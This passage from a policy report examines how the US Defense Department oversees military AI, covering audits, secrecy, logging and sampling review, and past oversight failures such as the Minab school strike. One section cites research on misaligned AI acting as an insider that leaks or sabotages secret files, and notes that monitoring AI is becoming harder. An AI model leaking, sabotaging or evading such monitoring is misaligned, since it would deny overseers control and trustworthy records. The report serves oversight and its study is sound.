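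DoD OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Security Agency's Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) is classified, but its public page points to a copy in the department's freedom-of-information reading room, presumably with the secret parts removed. According to a short summary in NSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress*, the NSA had taken steps to use AI in its operations but needed a better inventory of its AI and clearer requirements for documenting AI tools. The inspectors also thought the department's AI centre could improve its reports to Congress on AI. They made three recommendations.

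The same semiannual report states that the NSA did not refuse, restrict or delay the inspector general's access to records in the six months it covers. That supports the department's argument that insiders with clearances can inspect secret systems. The report also shows that an agency with such inspectors could still lack a complete inventory of its own AI.

The review most relevant to targeting concerns Maven. DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024) opened the review on 9 September 2024, and the final report followed on 10 February 2026. The review examined the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. NGA took over Maven's imagery work in December 2022. The CDAO took over the rest of Maven.

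The public entry for DoW OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* shows one open recommendation but replaces its text with "Report is Classified". Yet NGA OIG's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) prints what is apparently the same recommendation in full. The recommendation is for NGA to write down a formal process for adding AI to Maven, with milestones, a plan for maintaining the software and a way to prioritize users' requests. The inspectors found that NGA had no such process.

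The rest of the summary is favourable. It concludes that the NGA had made "significant progress" in using Maven and had supplied it to other parts of the department in accordance with policy. Two inspectors general reached that conclusion with access that no outsider has, so it is some of the best public evidence for the department's case. But the published summary does not cover how many objects Maven misses or mislabels, and its favourable findings probably do not apply to the language models in the Maven Smart System. The classified report may contain error rates, but its stated aim was to assess how well the NGA had adopted Maven and supplied it to others, and the NGA could do both well even if the software were often wrong.

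The inspector general is now checking whether officials acted on earlier recommendations. DoW OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), a notice dated 29 June, announced a review of open recommendations from five reports: the Maven report, the 2024 report on the CDAO, a classified 2023 report on how the department's intelligence agencies use software that processes human language, and two reports on quantum technologies. The notice contains no findings because the review was just beginning.

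The inclusion of the 2024 report means that the department had not fully met the report's recommendations after 19 months. The evaluators had asked for both the charter and a more detailed instruction on AI. The charter exists, so the instruction is probably still outstanding.

### Staff and purchases

The staff shortage may extend well beyond the seven empty posts at the CDAO, but the department has had no reliable way to measure it. In December 2023, GAO reported that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions required AI skills. Officials had described the kinds of work AI specialists do but had not made anyone responsible for the next steps, such as marking the relevant jobs in personnel databases.

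The department told GAO in August 2024 that it planned to mark the jobs by September 2026 and complete related work by March 2027, but needed more money. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further information, and two of its three recommendations were open and the third was partly carried out. Until the department finishes this work, it cannot say with confidence whether it has enough people to test the models it is buying.

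Buying AI also requires expertise, because the contract can determine whether the department may test a model and what data it receives. FEDweek reported an earlier GAO finding that the department had no department-wide guidance on acquiring AI, although many of its components were already acquiring it.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published on 13 April, covers 13 purchases at four agencies. Four were the department's, and GAO chose them after reviewing a classified list of more than 200 AI activities with officials. Congress's auditors can therefore see at least some of what the department keeps from the public.

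None of the four agencies systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, and officials said their policies did not require it. A contracting officer who discovers too late that an agreement lacks a testing requirement may therefore never warn colleagues about to sign a similar one. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to change its policy. Eighteen days after the report came out, the department announced the eight agreements for classified networks. The contracts GAO studied date from February 2025 or earlier, so the report does not show whether the new agreements avoid the old mistakes.

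### Can an audit show whether the AI works?

The audits give critics good evidence that the department has been slow to build its own system of supervision. Officials accepted many of the findings, and auditors who report to different authorities found similar problems with inventories and policies. But poor paperwork does not prove that a system is dangerous. A team may test its software carefully but document the work badly, or complete every form for a model that mistakes ambulances for army trucks. The public findings are therefore little evidence of how accurate the department's systems are.

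The department has also carried out some recommendations. In 2022, GAO recommended that the department regularly review whether its AI strategy needed updating. The CDAO set up a yearly review in March 2024, which satisfied GAO. A current strategy and a complete inventory make an office easier to hold to account, so changes like these are worthwhile, but they are improvements to management.

An audit of performance would have to examine what the software did. Auditors could run the usual labelled-image test on an image-recognition program, using pictures from recent operations. For a program that ranks targets, they could sample its recommendations from the logs, including some that officers rejected, and check them against what the department later learned about each site. The security inspections of 2020 show that the inspector general's staff can examine working systems as well as documents,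 although checking a password rule is far easier than finding out what was inside a building.

Audits are also slow compared with the department's 30-day target for deploying new models. The Maven evaluation took 17 months and GAO's latest audit about two years. By the time auditors published an error rate, the department might have replaced the model several times. Auditors could instead examine the department's own tests, much as financial auditors check a company's controls and a sample of its transactions. They would check whether the department had tested each new version before use, repeat some of the tests and find out what happened when a model failed. This would work only if the department employed enough testers and kept their results.

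## What do secrecy and opaque models keep supervisors from seeing?

To measure how often a model on a classified network is wrong, an auditor needs its logs, its test results and someone who can judge both. Secrecy can stop the auditor from bringing these together, even when everyone involved works for the government and holds a clearance. The models are also opaque, and even their developers often cannot explain why they gave a particular answer.

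### How secrecy divides insiders

Under the need-to-know rule, insiders keep information from one another as well as from the public. In the podcast *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), about a book of the same name, law professor Alan Rozenshtein recalled that when he worked in government, he had no idea what was happening two feet in front of him.

A model can combine intelligence that secrecy rules keep separate. A model that ranks targets might use satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports, each from a different special access programme. The lawyer who reviews the ranking may have access to only one of the three programmes. She can see that the model rated a house as a command post, but not the intercepted call behind the rating, so she can't tell if someone mistranslated the call.

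The Marine Corps respondent's answer to GAO about missing Responsible AI tools suggests that test tools face the same barriers. Outside specialists face them too. A university researcher who knows how a certain kind of model tends to fail would need a clearance and then a place on the programme's access list. Security officers have reason to be slow to approve new people or software, since each is another possible leak.

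Secrecy may also keep one programme from learning about a failure found in another. Suppose a Navy unit finds that the newest version of a model confuses dates when it translates a particular dialect, and an Air Force unit in another programme is using the same version on the same dialect. The Navy unit may be unable to name the dialect in a warning, because that could reveal whom it is listening to. It could still warn that the version mishandles dates in translations, which would probably be enough to prompt the Air Force to run its own test. But someone must be assigned to write such notices and have enough access to know who needs them.

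The secrecy is often justified. If testers found that a recognition program misses trucks under a certain kind of netting, publishing the result would show hostile armies how to hide their trucks. Error rates for each region could show where US intelligence is thin. Insiders can also check things that no academic or journalist could, such as whether later intelligence confirmed that a building the model labelled a depot was one. These are strong reasons to keep test results from the public, but much weaker reasons to keep them from a cleared tester in another programme.

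### Does the department's inventory include secret AI?

In March 2022, GAO reported that the department's first inventory of its AI left out classified activities. Officials said they would fix this in later phases. GAO's report was a public version of a more sensitive one and omitted the details the department wanted to protect.

It is unclear whether later phases of the inventory added classified activities. GAO had recommended a plan with milestones for completing the inventory, so the department could satisfy the recommendation before the inventory was complete. It eventually did so with a high-level roadmap, which it drew up after the White House budget office asked how it would keep track of its AI investments. When GAO closed the recommendation, it did not say whether the inventory now covered classified activities.

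GAO's auditors reviewed a classified list of secret AI for their April 2026 report on purchases, so some record does exist. It is unclear how much of that list is included in the 378 use cases that officials reported to GAO.

The gap matters most when a model turns out to be faulty. If a supplier discovered that one version of its model invents map coordinates, the CDAO would have to find every system that uses that version, including systems in programmes whose existence is secret. It could do that only if each programme had told someone which version it runs. A handful of people with access to every programme could keep a list of these versions without making it public.

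The department has not yet settled who must inform whom about its AI work. In 2022, GAO also asked for guidance on each component's role in that work. The CDAO's charter appeared in November 2024, but in August 2026 officials were still working on the directive that would define the other components' roles. They expected to finish it by April 2027.

### Deeks's double black box

With a complete inventory, supervisors would know where a model is running, but not why it gives the answers it does. In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks treats secrecy and opaque models as one problem. Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, spent ten years as a State Department lawyer and was deputy legal adviser to President Biden's National Security Council in 2021 and 2022. Engineers call a device a "black box" when they can see its inputs and outputs but not what happens in between.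 Deeks's outer box is the secrecy around national security decisions, and the inner box is the AI that officials use to help make them.

Image recognition and language models run on neural networks, which turn an input into an answer through a huge number of numerical settings. Training adjusts these settings together, and no single one stands for "tank" or "terrorist", so an engineer cannot look up the reason for an answer. Researchers are working on ways to interpret the settings, but Deeks expects the problem to last. She adds that a system can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

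Deeks asks how secrecy and opaque models affect legality, competence, accountability and the duty to give reasons for a decision. She chose these procedural values because people who will never agree on whether to build a weapon may still agree on how the government should decide.

The book argues that government lawyers will struggle to find out what data trained a model, especially if a contractor trained it, so they may be unable to tell whether the government collected some of that data without a required warrant. Lawyers have made similar mistakes with simpler technology. According to Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from the book, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence once misunderstood how the NSA's surveillance tools worked and so misinformed the FISA court. Deeks also expects power to shift from lawyers to engineers, who decide which outcomes a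 model should favour and may have no training in law.

Secrecy can make decisions less competent because fewer people get the chance to object. AI could shrink that group further, to the few who understand the model. In interviews with staff of the National Security Commission on AI, an expert group Congress created, officials at several levels freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. The commission finished its work in 2021. Many more officials have used a chatbot since then, but daily use does not teach them how often it is wrong about a satellite image.

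Deeks argues that secrecy and opaque models each make it harder to hold anyone accountable. After a secret drone strike that kills civilians, outsiders may be unable to tell whether the Department of Defense or the CIA carried it out. If AI helped choose the target, even insiders may disagree about whether to blame the supplier, the people who prepared the data or the officer who approved the strike. The officer may also be unable to give any better reason for the strike than the model's recommendation.

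When nobody can explain how a model works, people have to learn from experience when to trust it, and secrecy also limits that experience. Millions of people use the public versions of commercial models, and thousands of researchers compare notes on how they fail. But a model adapted for a secret task may have a few dozen users, who are not allowed to discuss it with anyone outside the programme.

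Part of Deeks's argument fits some systems better than others. A tester can measure how often a program mistakes buses for troop carriers without knowing why, and a low, well-measured error rate may be all a commander needs. The lack of an explanation is a bigger problem when nobody can check the answer soon afterwards, as with a prediction that someone will become a terrorist.

### Her remedies, and the replies

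Deeks proposes that Congress pass a law modeled on the one for covert action, which requires the president to personally approve each secret operation abroad and inform Congress. The new law would require the president to sign off on very high-risk uses of AI after hearing from several agencies and their lawyers. In *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay based on the book, she also suggests a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff, and regular reports to Congress if it cannot agree on such a law.

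Within the executive branch, she wants lawyers involved before engineers choose a model's data. She also wants several agencies to review high-risk tools, as Presidents Obama and Biden arranged for targeted killings. The reviewers would then include officials who don't need the tool and so have less reason to approve it too easily. She also looks to allies, who may see American systems when they fight alongside US forces and can refuse to cooperate if they object to them. *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026) describes a March 2026 lecture in which she still recommended presidential approval but doubted that international agreements would achieve much.

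Rozenshtein objected in the podcast that these remedies address only secrecy, not the opacity of the models. A congressional committee can summon an official, but the official may have to answer that the error rate is low and nobody knows why the model chose a particular house. Deeks largely conceded the point, but replied that officials who expect the question will push for systems that can give some explanation, and that Congress could withhold money until a system reached a set level of accuracy.

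He also pointed out that people give false reasons for what they do, often without knowing it. Deeks answered that Congress can question a cabinet secretary repeatedly until it can tell whether the account is consistent. But a model is easier to question than a person in one respect. Testers can run it a thousand times on the same case and change one detail each time, for instance by removing a parked truck from the image to see whether the model still identifies the house as a command post. An officer couldn't repeat a decision that way. To run these tests, though, the testers need the exact version of the model that was used and all the input it had at the time.

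Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, raises a more practical difficulty. In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, her review of the book, Patel (2025) notes that laws on covert action and war powers assume separate, identifiable acts. Software that supports a command post may give advice continuously. Nobody could notify Congress of each answer, and few members would know what to make of them. A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring notice of each new deployment and each serious error, but lawmakers would have to define which errors are serious.

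Patel is more hopeful about publication. She thinks the government can probably reveal more about its AI than it usually admits, because it has released edited versions of FISA court opinions on programmes it had long kept hidden. She also thinks that preparing such disclosures would strengthen internal overseers, since agencies would almost certainly have to involve them. One of her ideas was to publish unclassified summaries of the inventories required by Biden's 2024 memorandum. Trump has rescinded that memorandum, so the summaries would now depend on a new rule.

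The Georgetown law professor Martin Lederman questioned whether AI is a new kind of problem. Intelligence agencies already use highly secret techniques that few outsiders understand, and he asked whether AI is any different if it is generally accurate, according to *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box* in Law Weekly, the University of Virginia law school's newspaper. The comparison is fair, but it assumes the accuracy that supervisors are trying to establish. Lederman was more pessimistic than Deeks about executive branch lawyers, saying they cannot act as a check because intelligence officials under Trump must give the president what he wants or lose their jobs.

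Deeks does not accuse officials of bad faith, and she thinks outsiders underrate the internal checks, such as meetings where lawyers from different agencies argue over a plan. Her case is therefore partly compatible with the department's. Insiders can supervise these systems if they have the necessary records, skills and access.

### What it takes to monitor a model in use

*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's "monitorability" as how well people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Many of the techniques are new, and the institute warns that nobody yet understands their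 limits well.

The basic requirements are less mysterious. The table lists four and suggests who could look after each on a classified network.

| Requirement | What a supervisor can learn from it | Who could hold it or do it |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of requests and answers | What the model did in a particular case | The network's security staff, with access for the inspector general |
| Copies of old versions | Whether an error happens again, and what sets it off | The CDAO or the office that runs the system |
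| Repeated tests | Whether an update has made the model worse | The testing office, or another team outside the programme |
| Human review of samples | Errors that nobody thought to test for | Analysts and lawyers from another unit with access to the same programmes |

Investigators need a log that records the user's question, the model's answer, the documents the model read, its standing instructions, its version number and what the user did next. If the log shows only that an analyst asked about a compound and the model identified it as a weapons store, investigators cannot tell whether the model misread an accurate report or repeated an inaccurate one.

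Investigators may need old versions because, with a 30-day target for new models, the model involved in a strike may no longer be in use when an investigation begins six months later. Even with the right version, a language model can answer the same question differently on different days, so investigators would have to ask it many times and count how often the error recurred.

To test a model repeatedly, a team needs a collection of real cases with known answers. It should keep these cases from the developers, who might otherwise tune the model to pass. Secret networks are a good source of cases because they hold years of intelligence that analysts have since confirmed or disproved. The team also needs to add new cases regularly, or it will keep testing how well the model understands past conflicts instead of current ones.

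An inspector general's review is less independent if the office that wants the system also holds the logs, runs the tests and picks the samples, because the inspector can see only what that office decided to keep. A second copy of the logs under someone else's control would prevent that. It would also put the programme's most sensitive questions in one more place, so security officers would have reason to object. Letting a few inspectors read the logs without taking copies might solve this.

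The department's strongest technical argument is that classified networks can log everything. The government already monitors what people do on them, as Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo from the safety laboratory Apollo Research and the advocacy group AI Policy Network. An office that uses a commercial chatbot may have to ask the supplier for records, whereas the department can keep its own. A good log would give investigators better evidence than they have about most human decisions.

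But the rules behind this monitoring were mostly written for spies and careless employees, and many define an insider as "a person" or "personnel". Pistillo and colleagues argue that an AI model with access to secret files can also leak or sabotage them, by mistake or because it pursues a goal nobody intended. They want agencies to test models for such behaviour in the settings where they will work, monitor them continuously and block harmful actions. Their examples come mainly from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that this does not show that a model will act that way in normal use. The gap in the rules is still worth closing, because if the log records an agent's actions under the account of the officer who started it, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the officer or the agent opened a file.

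Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found in tests for UK AISI that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

### A thousand recommendations a day

A log is useful only if somebody reads it. If a model made 1,000 recommendations a day and each got a five-minute legal review, the reviews would take about 83 hours a day. That would require eleven lawyers working eight-hour shifts without a break, or about 15 if everyone had two days off a week. All of them would need access to the same secret programmes, so the unit could not simply borrow lawyers from other offices.

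These numbers are invented. In practice, analysts would throw out many recommendations before a lawyer saw them, and some would be too trivial to need one. Even so, a lawyer with five minutes could check that the file includes a military reason for an attack and an estimate of civilian harm, but could hardly find out who lives in the building.

Civilian agencies have faced the same shortage with less dangerous software. An Agriculture Department technology official said cuts made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop (Will 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

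One lawyer could instead check a random sample of 50 of the day's 1,000 recommendations in just over four hours. If ten of each day's recommendations are seriously wrong, there is about a 60% chance that a day's sample contains none of them. Over a week, the lawyer has a 97% chance of seeing at least one. By then the model will have made 70 bad recommendations, and the lawyer will have seen, on average, three or four of them.

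A random sample is a decent way to find out that a model has a problem, but it is unlikely to stop a particular mistake. Rare errors are even harder to catch this way. An error that occurs once in 10,000 recommendations would happen every ten days but appear in the sample only about once every 200 days, and the lawyer would still have to recognise it.

Reviewers could sensibly concentrate on dangerous cases, for instance by reading every recommendation to bomb a site near a school. They would still need to check a random sample of the other recommendations, because the information used to identify dangerous cases may be wrong. If the database lists a school as a barracks, as reportedly happened before the strike in Iran, the recommendation would be grouped with those for ordinary military targets.

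The other option is to have software do the first reading. Taylor and colleagues note that developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. Suppose a second model catches nine of the ten bad recommendations and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 good ones. The lawyers would have about 59 cases to read, which would take five hours. That is slightly more work than reading the random sample, but they could stop nine mistakes a day instead of an average of one every two days.

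That is a large improvement, and a department short of lawyers should take it seriously. But somebody would have to establish the 90% figure in the example by using secret cases with known answers. The mistakes that get through are also unlikely to be random. Two models that use the same outdated database will both accept the barracks, and two with similar training may misinterpret the same slang. Reviewers would therefore need to check some of the recommendations that the second model passed, ideally against a source that neither model had used.

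### AI that helps to decide what is secret

The department has a similar volume problem with classification itself. In a notice to industry in August 2026, it described outdated guidance, high error rates, frequent over-classification and hundreds of officials authorized to classify information. It also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At one minute a page, reading them would take 2.3 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,100 people.

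Under its October pilot, the department has six months to begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system is to become the "single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions, according to DefenseScoop. In these decisions, a specially appointed official determines for the first time that a kind of information is secret, and other staff then mark their documents accordingly. It is unclear to what extent the software would make these decisions itself, rather than only record them and suggest answers.

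Automating classification could help supervisors. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told DefenseScoop that automation could reduce over-classification and help information reach organisations that need it. A test report that is classified too highly may never reach another service's safety team, and a tool that applied the rules consistently could lower the marking on thousands of these reports.

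Wallin also warned that AI could misclassify information faster than people do, and that an enemy might piece together a secret from many harmless-looking releases. Overclassification would attract less attention than a leak caused by marking a document too low, because the people who could have used an overclassified document do not know to complain. If the developers trained the tools on past decisions, the tools may repeat the overclassification in those decisions. A cleared reviewer outside the Air Force could check for this by regularly sampling documents that the system marked secret and asking what harm each would do if released.

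## How has internal supervision of secret programmes performed?

The executive branch supervised secret programmes for decades before it had language models, and enough of that history is now public to test whether insiders can catch their own side's mistakes. In four prominent cases, insiders usually knew about a fault before anyone else, but they were slower to correct it than to notice it. The public usually learned of it through a leak, a lawsuit or a reporter.

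### The NSA's phone records

In May 2006 the FISA court began approving the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which had started in 2001 on the president's authority alone. Analysts could search the records only with phone numbers they had reason to link to terrorism. The NSA's lawyers, its inspector general and the Justice Department checked that analysts followed this rule, and the court renewed its permission about every 90 days.

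At a briefing in January 2009, Justice Department lawyers learned that an automated NSA system was comparing each day's new records with a list of about 17,800 phone numbers. Only about 1,900 of those numbers had met the court's test. The lawyers told the court within a week, but by then the breach had lasted more than two and a half years, and the NSA had repeatedly given the court inaccurate descriptions of the list. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that March that the agency had "so frequently and systemically violated" the privacy safeguards that a critical part of them had "never functioned effectively". The NSA's director told him that "no single person" had a complete technical understanding of the system.

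Walton took away the NSA's power to choose its own search terms and returned it six months later, after the agency had reviewed the programme and found further breaches. This part of the record supports the department's case, because government lawyers found and reported the fault, and a judge who could shut the programme down made the agency fix it. But none of them asked in public whether the law allowed the collection or whether it was useful. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found no terrorist threat to the United States where the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation.

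Snowden's documents included an internal audit from May 2012, which counted 2,776 incidents in 12 months in which the NSA had collected, stored, searched or shared protected communications without authority. The audit covered only the agency's headquarters and other sites near Washington. In the largest group of incidents, a foreigner whose phone the NSA was monitoring had entered the United States, which the agency often could not have foreseen. The total is hard to interpret, because a typing error could count as one incident, and so did the retention of 3,032 files that the court had ordered the agency to destroy.

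The NSA's staff found and recorded these incidents themselves, as internal supervisors should. But Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, did not receive the audit until after The Washington Post asked her staff about it.

### The CIA's inspector general

In 2002 the CIA began to use harsh interrogation methods on suspected terrorists in secret prisons, after the Justice Department advised that the methods were legal. The agency's lawyers were supposed to make sure interrogators stayed within the limits of that advice.

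The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, opened a review in January 2003 after the agency's operations staff told him about a prisoner's death and unauthorised interrogation methods. His team conducted more than 100 interviews, read some 38,000 pages and watched videotapes of interrogations. In his May 2004 report, he described how an interrogator had threatened a prisoner with a handgun and a power drill. Interrogators had waterboarded another prisoner, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, 183 times in one month, using far more water than the Justice Department had assumed in its advice. Helgerson called some of the methods "unauthorized, improvised, inhumane, and undocumented".

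The 2004 review of the CIA's detention and interrogation programme by John Helgerson, the agency's inspector general, is the best example of an insider finding serious faults in a secret programme. Helgerson had access that no journalist or court had at the time, and he used it to criticise a programme that the president supported. Within weeks, the CIA's director suspended the coercive interrogation methods and asked for new legal advice.

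But Helgerson could not enforce his findings. The CIA resumed some of the methods later in 2004, the Justice Department approved them again in 2005, and President Obama ended the programme in January 2009. In 2005 a senior CIA official had the videotapes destroyed, which removed evidence that later investigators wanted. In 2007 a new director, Michael Hayden, ordered an inquiry into the inspector general's own work. Most of Helgerson's report became public only in August 2009, after the American Civil Liberties Union sued for it. In 2014 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the CIA had impeded the inspector general's oversight. The agency disputed many of the committee's conclusions.

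### The drone strike in Kabul

On 29 August 2021, during the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a car in Kabul. The military first said that the strike had removed an imminent threat to the airport and that there was no sign of civilian casualties. The next day CNN and The New York Times reported relatives' accounts that it had killed ten members of one family, including children. On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, still called it a "righteous strike". On 10 September The New York Times reported that the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group and had apparently been loading water containers, not explosives. A week later the Defense Department admitted that the strike had killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

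The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike in about six weeks. He worked outside the command responsible for it and found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and "confirmation bias": analysts who already believed they were following a bomber interpreted a day of ordinary errands as preparations for an attack. He proposed putting someone in the strike team to argue against the identification of the target. The department punished nobody. Said summarised his findings for reporters, but the report remained classified.

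Military records that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit and described in January 2023 show that analysts reported possible civilian deaths within minutes of the strike. Within three hours, they had assessed that it had killed at least three children. The internal check had therefore worked quickly, although reporters seemed at first to have discovered the mistake. Milley still praised the operation three days after the strike. Either the assessment did not reach him in a form he believed, or he discounted it. AI is not known to have helped choose the target.

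### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, US forces struck a school in Minab, in southern Iran, in the most serious case so far from a war in which the department used AI widely. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, though some other estimates are lower. Air Force Times reported that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

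Insiders again recognised the problem quickly. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Reuters reported on 5 March that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By 11 March the military had opened a formal investigation (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*). The department assigned it to a general from outside Central Command, the military command for the Middle East.

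What happened next is disputed. The military normally assesses the damage from a major strike in three stages, and the Defense Intelligence Agency usually carries out the third, a full review of the intelligence. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that the first two stages took less than a week and indicated that the United States was responsible, but that nobody had ordered the third as of early July. His sources called this unprecedented for a noteworthy strike. They said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when the agency's assessment of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted the president's claims and its director later lost his job.

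Another explanation, which a US official gave Cohen, is that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the investigators had to be independent of every agency involved in the strike. That is a good reason to exclude the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, the agency had supplied the outdated information behind the target coordinates, so it would have been reviewing its own mistake.

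The same reasoning makes the handling of the general's report harder to defend. Lawmakers say he submitted a first version in April to Central Command, which had carried out the strike and still had the report in July. The official told Cohen that the case needed further examination because the failures went back years. Other sources said Central Command let only a few officers see the interview findings, even though commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have learned from them.

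The command's chief, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in May that the inquiry was nearly finished and was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). In a July letter, more than two dozen Democratic senators demanded the full report and a public version by the 20th (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). President Trump said around the same time that he didn't think there could be a conclusive report. NBC News reported that the department might classify the findings and never release them (Reader Supported News, *Pentagon*). In mid-October the department reportedly planned to withhold them until after the November elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026). It is unclear whether the department has published anything since.

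A missile hit the school, many children died, and the department investigated. The United States was very likely responsible, since officials told several news organisations of the same preliminary finding, but as of July the administration had not formally accepted responsibility. The reported explanations of the strike come from anonymous officials. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would break the law of war. No court or published investigation has ruled on that.

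### Did investigators examine the part AI played?

Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. More than 120 House Democrats asked the department whether the Maven Smart System had identified the school as a target. When reporters asked Central Command about AI, it declined to comment because the investigation was pending, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

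Most of the leaked accounts blame people and old data. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who said humans were at fault. Nobody seems to have compared older satellite images with recent ones, which showed a new wall and a separate entrance.

The reports differ on what the people involved knew. The Decoder relays a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen, partly because the military's systems did not exchange data. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* relays CNN's account that the target-development software displayed warnings to recheck old intelligence and commanders ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts could be true, since a general warning that data is old is different from a note that a building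 has changed. But they call for different remedies, because connecting the databases would have fixed the first problem but not the second.

Even if no model chose the school, AI may have contributed to the strike by speeding up targeting. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said the department had relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Staff with more targets to verify and less time for each are more likely to click past a warning, so a finding that humans were to blame would not settle whether AI contributed. Lawfare similarly argues that AI magnifies old sources of error such as bad data, but says the main thing the military lacks is institutional commitment. Investigators could test whether pace mattered by comparing how often staff rechecked old intelligence on the first day of the war and in slower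 campaigns.

An earlier case had a clearer link to AI. In February 2024 a Central Command official said that machine learning had helped to identify the targets of US air strikes in Iraq. This was the first public statement that the technology had been used in particular strikes. According to the British monitoring group Airwars, which had recorded reports of up to three deaths, the department later admitted one civilian casualty. The admission alone does not show whether the software made a mistake, because a strike on a correctly identified rocket launcher can also harm a civilian nearby.

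### The offices that count civilian harm

After the Kabul strike and others that killed civilians, the department adopted a plan in August 2022 to reduce civilian harm and investigate it better. Federal law separately requires a policy on civilian casualties and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains staff and studies past mistakes. These measures could link civilian deaths to a wrong AI recommendation. Without them, developers may never learn that a target list contained an error.

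In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) reported that the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's 11 objectives by February 2025, but had not fully met any of them by the end of that September. Some of the problems began under President Biden. The steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for which tasks until December 2024, and it tracked progress with data that one official called incomplete and inaccurate.

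The larger reversal followed in February 2025, when the acting policy chief and the Secretary of the Army each proposed to abolish or greatly reduce the centre. Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but officials acted as though he had. The steering committee stopped meeting. The Army stopped paying for a database of civilian harm that was due to open in October 2025, and for instructors who trained "red teams", which challenge a plan's assumptions, including the identification of targets, much as Said had recommended after Kabul.

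The centre shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (The Intercept, 2026). Two defence officials said the centre's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate Minab. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), current and former officials said the plan would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. That is plausible for Minab, since the plan called for mapping where civilians are before an attack, but some of those making the claim had worked on the programme.

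The inspector general's office warned that the department might not comply with its own legally required policy and asked for a plan to fix this. The under secretary for policy replied that reviews were under way and that no plan was needed. One House member told Army leaders that they were "in violation of the law right now", Army Times (2026) reported. The centre's former head of harm assessments called the inspector general's report a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). Just Security notes doubts about the office's political independence after the events of 2025. Yet the office published a finding that embarrassed the Secretary, and it opened a review of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America, selects targets, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026). On this subject, the office has been limited more by its lack of power to make anyone act than by unwillingness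 to criticise.

Because so few people investigate civilian harm, official counts are weak evidence of how much has occurred. Cooper told senators in May that there was "one active civilian casualty investigation from the 13,629 munitions" used against Iran. He also said that the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran in which civilians were reportedly harmed. Some of those reports may be wrong, but the command cannot rule them out without a way to check them.

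The 2025 campaign in Yemen illustrates the delay. In The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026), two anonymous officials described the department's unpublished casualty report for that year. They said that 15 attacks were still under review more than a year later and that the report counted 153 civilians killed in Yemen. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238. The officials also said the report found that no civilians had died in the strikes on alleged drug boats. A department official said that the department had not yet submitted the report.

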